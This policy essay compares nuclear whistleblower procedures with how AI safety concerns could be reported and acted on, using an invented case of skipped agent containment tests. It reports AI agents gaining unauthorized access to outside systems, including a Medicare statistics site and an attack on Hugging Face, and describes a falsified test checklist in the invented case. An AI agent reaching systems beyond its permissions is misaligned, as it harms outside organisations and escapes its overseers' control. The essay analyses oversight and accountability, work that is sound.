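OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy lets employees report concerns through a hotline, anonymously if they wish, and forbids retaliation. OpenAI has also said that it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues noted that this statement did not clearly rule out punishing employees for such disclosures and did not appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

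Anthropic included a reporting process in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would take as its models became more capable. Employees could anonymously report a breach of the policy to the executive responsible for the policy. If the report concerned that executive, they could send it to the board of directors instead. Anthropic also promised not to use nondisparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

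The option to bypass an accused executive and report to the board addresses the problem at Peach Bottom, where the NRC asked Exelon to assess its own managers. But employees also need to know what a policy promises, and outsiders need to see the policies to compare them. AIWI runs the Publish Your Policies campaign to persuade companies to release theirs.

A published policy would still not show whether the channel works. In the early 1980s, TVA had a formal policy of encouraging employees to voice concerns, but few used its internal office. An AI company could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to resolve them and how many it found to be valid. SB 53 requires large developers to give their directors summaries of reports and responses, so these companies already have to collect some of this information.

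## An AI safety report put through the nuclear procedure

In this invented case, an engineer at a frontier developer in San Francisco works on a nine-person team that trains AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Before an agent trains with internet access, the company's published safety framework requires containment tests to check that the agent cannot get into systems it has no permission to use. The engineer finds that one training run began without these tests, although an internal checklist marks them as complete. She tells her manager, and two weeks later the company moves her to a team that works on billing software.

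At a nuclear plant, the NRC would separate her report into a technical concern (whether the containment works), a wrongdoing concern (whether someone falsified the checklist) and a retaliation concern (why the company moved her). The left-hand column below lists five things the agency relies on to settle the first two and act on the answer. The matches between nuclear and AI oversight here are inferences from the written rules, except where a named source makes the comparison.

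| What the NRC relies on | California | US federal bodies | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over the activity | SB 53 covers large developers' management of catastrophic risk | No agency has established authority over the training of models | The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| A written requirement | The company's own framework | None on containment | The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
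| Staff who can judge the claim | None assigned to employees' reports | Government testers, who work with companies by agreement | Technical specialists and a scientific panel |
| Access to the site and records | The Attorney General's general powers, but no inspectors | Mostly by agreement | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model |
| Power to stop the work | Penalties of up to $1 million, but no licence to suspend | None specific to AI training | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

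### Finding an office that can take the report

A nuclear worker can report to any NRC employee, who has to pass the report on. The AI engineer has to work out which office has authority over a training run, and her choice may affect whether the law protects her. She trains agents and does not assess their risks, so she may have to rely on California's general statute instead of SB 53's special protection. She would then need to report a violation of law, and the skipped tests probably count as one, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

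An AI safety law can fail to cover a real danger. California's SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the gap a mistake.

The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. It polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it might ask whether the company misled customers about its framework, but it has no engineers dedicated to determining whether the agent can escape. The EU's AI Office is better equipped, though European employment law would give the engineer little protection if she lost her job in California.

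Under the NRC procedure, staff should refer a nuclear concern to a state regulator if it falls within that regulator's jurisdiction. AI regulators have no comparable system for passing employees' reports to one another, so a report may not be forwarded if it goes to the wrong office.

### What a review board would need to know

An Allegation Review Board would first ask whether the report describes an overriding safety issue. For the AI engineer's report, the answer depends on what the agent can do, which systems it can reach and whether the run is still going. The NRC's normal limit of 30 days for a first meeting would be too long if the agent is still online. A slow valve may stay slow for months, but an agent could cause damage and finish its run before the board met. An AI board would therefore need to use the emergency procedure more readily and have someone on call who could judge the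 danger from an incomplete description.

Some people outside the companies have the necessary expertise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risks of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write out as they work. But METR did this by invitation, and California does not have to ask METR or any similar group to assess an employee's report.

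The board would also need a standard for judging the missing tests. At Millstone, Galatis could compare the heat going into the fuel pool with the amount engineers had analyzed. The AI engineer has a strong case only because her company's framework requires containment tests before internet access. If the framework had required "appropriate precautions" instead, the company could argue that a brief review was enough. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards." If an amendment set minimum containment tests for every large developer, a regulator could enforce a standard that the company had not written itself.

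The NRC also considers whether a fault at one plant could exist at others. After Galatis's report, it found 15 reactors whose practices or documents needed to change. Someone who received the engineer's report would want to ask other developers about their containment tests. Neither a company's internal channel nor an outside evaluator that works with only one company can do this.

### Asking the company, and how long the answer can take

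The NRC would probably not ask the company to investigate the checklist, because the request could alert whoever falsified it and point to the engineer. An agency without inspectors may have to rely on the company for the facts and wait until the company is ready to provide them.

OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows how long reporting can take. On June 18, 2026, one of its AI agents gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's national health insurance, while researching medical spending. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the company had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. That was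 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

The Australian government then caused further delay. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the problem on September 15, classified it as low impact, and told Australia's digital intelligence agency. On September 19, an official in the responsible minister's office asked whether anyone had told the country's AI Safety Institute. Nobody had, and the institute and the prime minister's office learned of the problem later that day.

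Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He apologized and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The government therefore depended on the company to tell it. An employee who saw the internal record in August could have shortened the delay by a month, but only if she knew whom to contact and that person understood the message.

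OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents six days after its email. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track," which, according to Tom's Hardware, appears to allow delays for security reasons. It is reasonable to wait until a weakness is fixed before publishing it, but that doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the affected organization.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. The invented company is still training its agent, so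 the engineer might know about an escape that the company would not have to report. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would also expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Inspection, finding and remedy

An inspector could check the engineer's claim by comparing the checklist with the company's computer logs. If the logs show no test on the date in the checklist, the checklist is false, just as building entry records exposed the false valve test in the earlier invented case. The inspector could then run the missing tests on the agent. But by then the company may have changed the agent or the system that confines it, and a test of the new version would not show whether the old one was safe. The inspector would therefore need the power to make the company preserve the original.

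The volume of records is another difficulty. Information Age reported that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, with help from its own AI models. No small team of officials could repeat that search. The engineer makes the officials' work much easier because she can name the run, the date and the missing test.

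Federal testers might have the skills to help, but their access depends on agreements with the companies. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, test major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Such an agreement does not necessarily let officials read an internal checklist or interview the people who filled it in. The European Commission's power to demand documents is more useful for this purpose.

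Suppose investigators confirm that someone falsified the checklist and that the agent can get out. In a nuclear case, the NRC could order the company to stop the work until it fixed the problem. California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but the training run could continue. The European Commission could keep the finished model out of the EU, which might persuade the company to stop but would not by itself end a training run in California.

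Two bills in Congress would add emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. One set of skipped tests probably would not meet either standard. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Most problems that nuclear workers report are also less urgent, and the NRC usually resolves them without an order.

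The engineer's retaliation claim depends much less on a regulator. She can sue in California, where the burdens of proof are much like those in a nuclear worker's case. A court can order her reinstatement without knowing whether the agent is safe.

### Hiding a name in a team of nine

The NRC tries to protect allegers from stigma among coworkers as well as punishment by employers. At a plant where hundreds of people work in shifts, many might have noticed a slow valve. In the invented case, perhaps three of the nine team members knew about the missing tests, and one of them had already complained to the manager, so leaving her name out of a letter to the company would do very little to hide her identity. Computer systems may also record who opened the checklist and when.

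A regulator could protect her better by making her concern look like part of a routine check. It might ask the company for the containment records of every recent run, or ask several companies for theirs. An outside reviewer could interview everyone on the team privately, as the consultants did at Watts Bar in 1985. These methods work only if the checks happen regularly, because a sudden request for every record two weeks after a complaint would still reveal who made it. Someone on a very small team may have to assume that her employer will identify her and rely on the law against retaliation.

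OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how contentious contact with outsiders can be. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, in part through work with an external organization that evaluates AI models. The researchers published an open letter asking the company to protect open discussion of safety and warning that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described.

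The public accounts do not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Other employees need to know in advance what they may tell an outside evaluator, because a company can punish a protected report in the same way as an improper disclosure. The NRC reduces this uncertainty at nuclear plants by banning agreements that discourage workers from giving it safety information.

### Secrets in an AI report

The law defines Safeguards Information, and regulations specify who may see it, how to store it and how to send it, but trade secrets have no such handling rules. A trade secret is information that a company tries to keep secret and that is valuable because it is secret, so the company largely decides what to treat as one. LawAI notes that an employee who wrongly discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Because of that risk, the engineer may leave out details that an investigator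 needs.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are among the more dangerous AI secrets to leak because anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's controls. The engineer can show that her company skipped a test without sending the weights to anyone. An inspector can examine the agent on the company's own computers, much as an NRC inspector examines a valve without taking it away.

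Findings about hazardous capabilities resemble Safeguards Information more closely. A test report that explains how a model helped someone design a biological weapon could be dangerous if it leaked, even if it had no commercial value. A government office that accepts such reports would need vetted staff, a secure way to receive files and a rule on what to tell the employee afterwards. As with security concerns at nuclear plants, an employee who is told little about the outcome cannot point out mistakes. A second reviewer with full access should therefore check any case the office cannot explain to the employee.

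The engineer's report is easier to handle because knowing that a company skipped a test doesn't help an attacker or a competitor much, unless the report also describes how the agent could escape.

### Contracts, enforceable frameworks and audits

The government could use its contracts with AI companies to impose some of the NRC's conditions, as the Energy Department does at Hanford. A contract could require a reporting channel that bypasses line management, prompt notice of incidents and access for inspectors. Gitau and colleagues point out that a federal law already protects employees of contractors and grant recipients who report wrongdoing. But the Energy Department is by far the most important customer for a Hanford contractor's work there, while a frontier developer with millions of other customers can more easily refuse the government's terms. Officials who depend on a company's models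 may also hesitate to end its contract. A contract for office software would not cover a training run unless it said so.

Safety frameworks cover more of what a company does internally. Once a state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, the promises in it work somewhat like the binding commitments in the NRC's 2009 order to TVA. But the NRC had to agree to TVA's commitments, while an AI developer writes its framework alone, so it could respond to the engineer's report by deleting the requirement for containment tests. A state could prevent this by setting minimum contents for frameworks and asking companies to justify any reduction. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how California carries out SB 53 will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

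Illinois's 2026 frontier AI law, SB 315, includes outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. An auditor who examines how a company works could find the false checklist, while someone who only tested the finished model might not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses this broader kind of audit, which covers companies' safety and security practices. An audit is still a poor substitute for responding to individual reports. It comes at set times and covers a sample of the company's work, so it may miss a single run or find the problem after the run has ended. A law could make audits more useful by letting employees contact the auditor in confidence and requiring the auditor to follow up.

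Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would instead license the organizations that assess AI developers, and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. An auditor that ignored the engineer's report would then risk losing its licence. But companies could choose the most lenient of several competing auditors, and officials might not discover the leniency until something went wrong. At Millstone, the NRC avoided part of this problem by approving a single overseer and checking its work while the overseer was still on site.

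### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that the company compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. NRC resident inspectors are another close parallel.

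| | NRC resident inspectors | METR's staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for being there | Federal law | An agreement with the company |
| Number | At least two at each operating plant | Six |
| What they can see | Equipment, tests, logbooks and the plant's records of faults | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams can see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
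| Employees' reports | Must pass them to the allegation program | The company encourages staff to share information with them |
| Control over publication | The NRC decides | No company veto, but the company can require narrowly defined redactions |
| If the company ignores a finding | The NRC can issue a violation, a fine or an order | METR can publish its criticism |

The agreement with METR is stronger than most voluntary arrangements. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If the invented engineer worked at Anthropic, she could tell METR about the checklist, and its staff might be able to look up the records. She would reach an expert much faster this way than by writing to the Attorney General. But METR has no duty to open a case, give her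 a written answer or meet a deadline, and its involvement gives her no extra legal protection.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture, will test models and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic will pay for that work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Millstone's overseer worked under a similar restriction.

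Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supported METR's access but thought that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The NRC has fewer than six resident inspectors at many plants, but they can call on visiting specialists and check the plant against detailed licence conditions. METR's staff also have to work out what to examine.

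METR had already shown that it would criticize Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers could then judge the report for themselves, but METR could not make Anthropic redo the analysis or delay a model. If containment tests were missing, METR could publish that too, but the training run could continue.

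### Whether AI developers should need a licence

Amodei now supports something close to licensing. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules modelled on aviation, under which a qualified third party would have to test the most capable models. The government could block or reverse a release over unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A nuclear company needs permission before it starts a reactor, but Amodei's proposal concentrates on release, so it might not help the invented engineer, whose agent is already on the internet during training.

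Regulators may not know enough to license AI well. Amodei thought so in 2023 and 2024, when it was unclear what form the risks would take and how to test for them. Rules written then might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He believes the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. His critics can reply that a standard set in 2026 may be out of date by 2028, and that the NRC's rules for conventional reactors have been hard to apply to new designs. One answer is to license auditors who can update their methods, although someone still has to judge the new methods.

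Licensing could also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than small ones. Supporters usually respond by proposing thresholds that exempt smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. The company Amodei leads would be among the first to qualify for a licence, which is a reason to examine his proposal carefully but not to reject it.

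President Trump has argued that strong regulation could drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy." The industry's best-known cost figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is also little help in judging what it would cost to license a handful of frontier developers under a single federal law.

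A government could misuse a licence to punish a company it disliked or favour one it preferred. Amodei wants limits on the grounds for blocking a model and safeguards against political favouritism. The NRC's history supports his concern, since the president's dismissal of a commissioner in 2025 led former officials to question the agency's independence. Nuclear licensees have a right to a hearing and an appeal in court. Giving AI companies the same right would make abuse harder, but it would also make the regulator slower.

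Opponents can also argue that companies hold back dangerous models even without a licensing requirement. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in September 2026 because it found the model unreliable. This is evidence of restraint, but the decision depended on managers receiving accurate information and choosing to act on it. In the invented case, managers reading the checklist would have seen the agent marked as having passed its tests.

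A licence would not guarantee that anyone listened to the engineer either. Exelon held a licence for Peach Bottom, and the NRC still accepted the company's answer about the sleeping guards. Laws could give the engineer much of what she needs, including an expert recipient for her report, access to the records and protection from retaliation, without requiring companies to get permission to train models. A regulator could even have the power to stop a dangerous training run without licensing the developer.

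The two approaches differ in who has to act first. Officials with the power to stop work must learn about the danger, gather enough evidence and defend their order in court while the run continues. If the company needs permission before it gives an agent internet access, the run cannot start until officials are satisfied, and an unresolved report from the engineer could delay it. This gives the company a strong reason to answer her. But a mistaken report could also delay harmless work, so a licensing agency would need staff who could quickly tell whether she was right.
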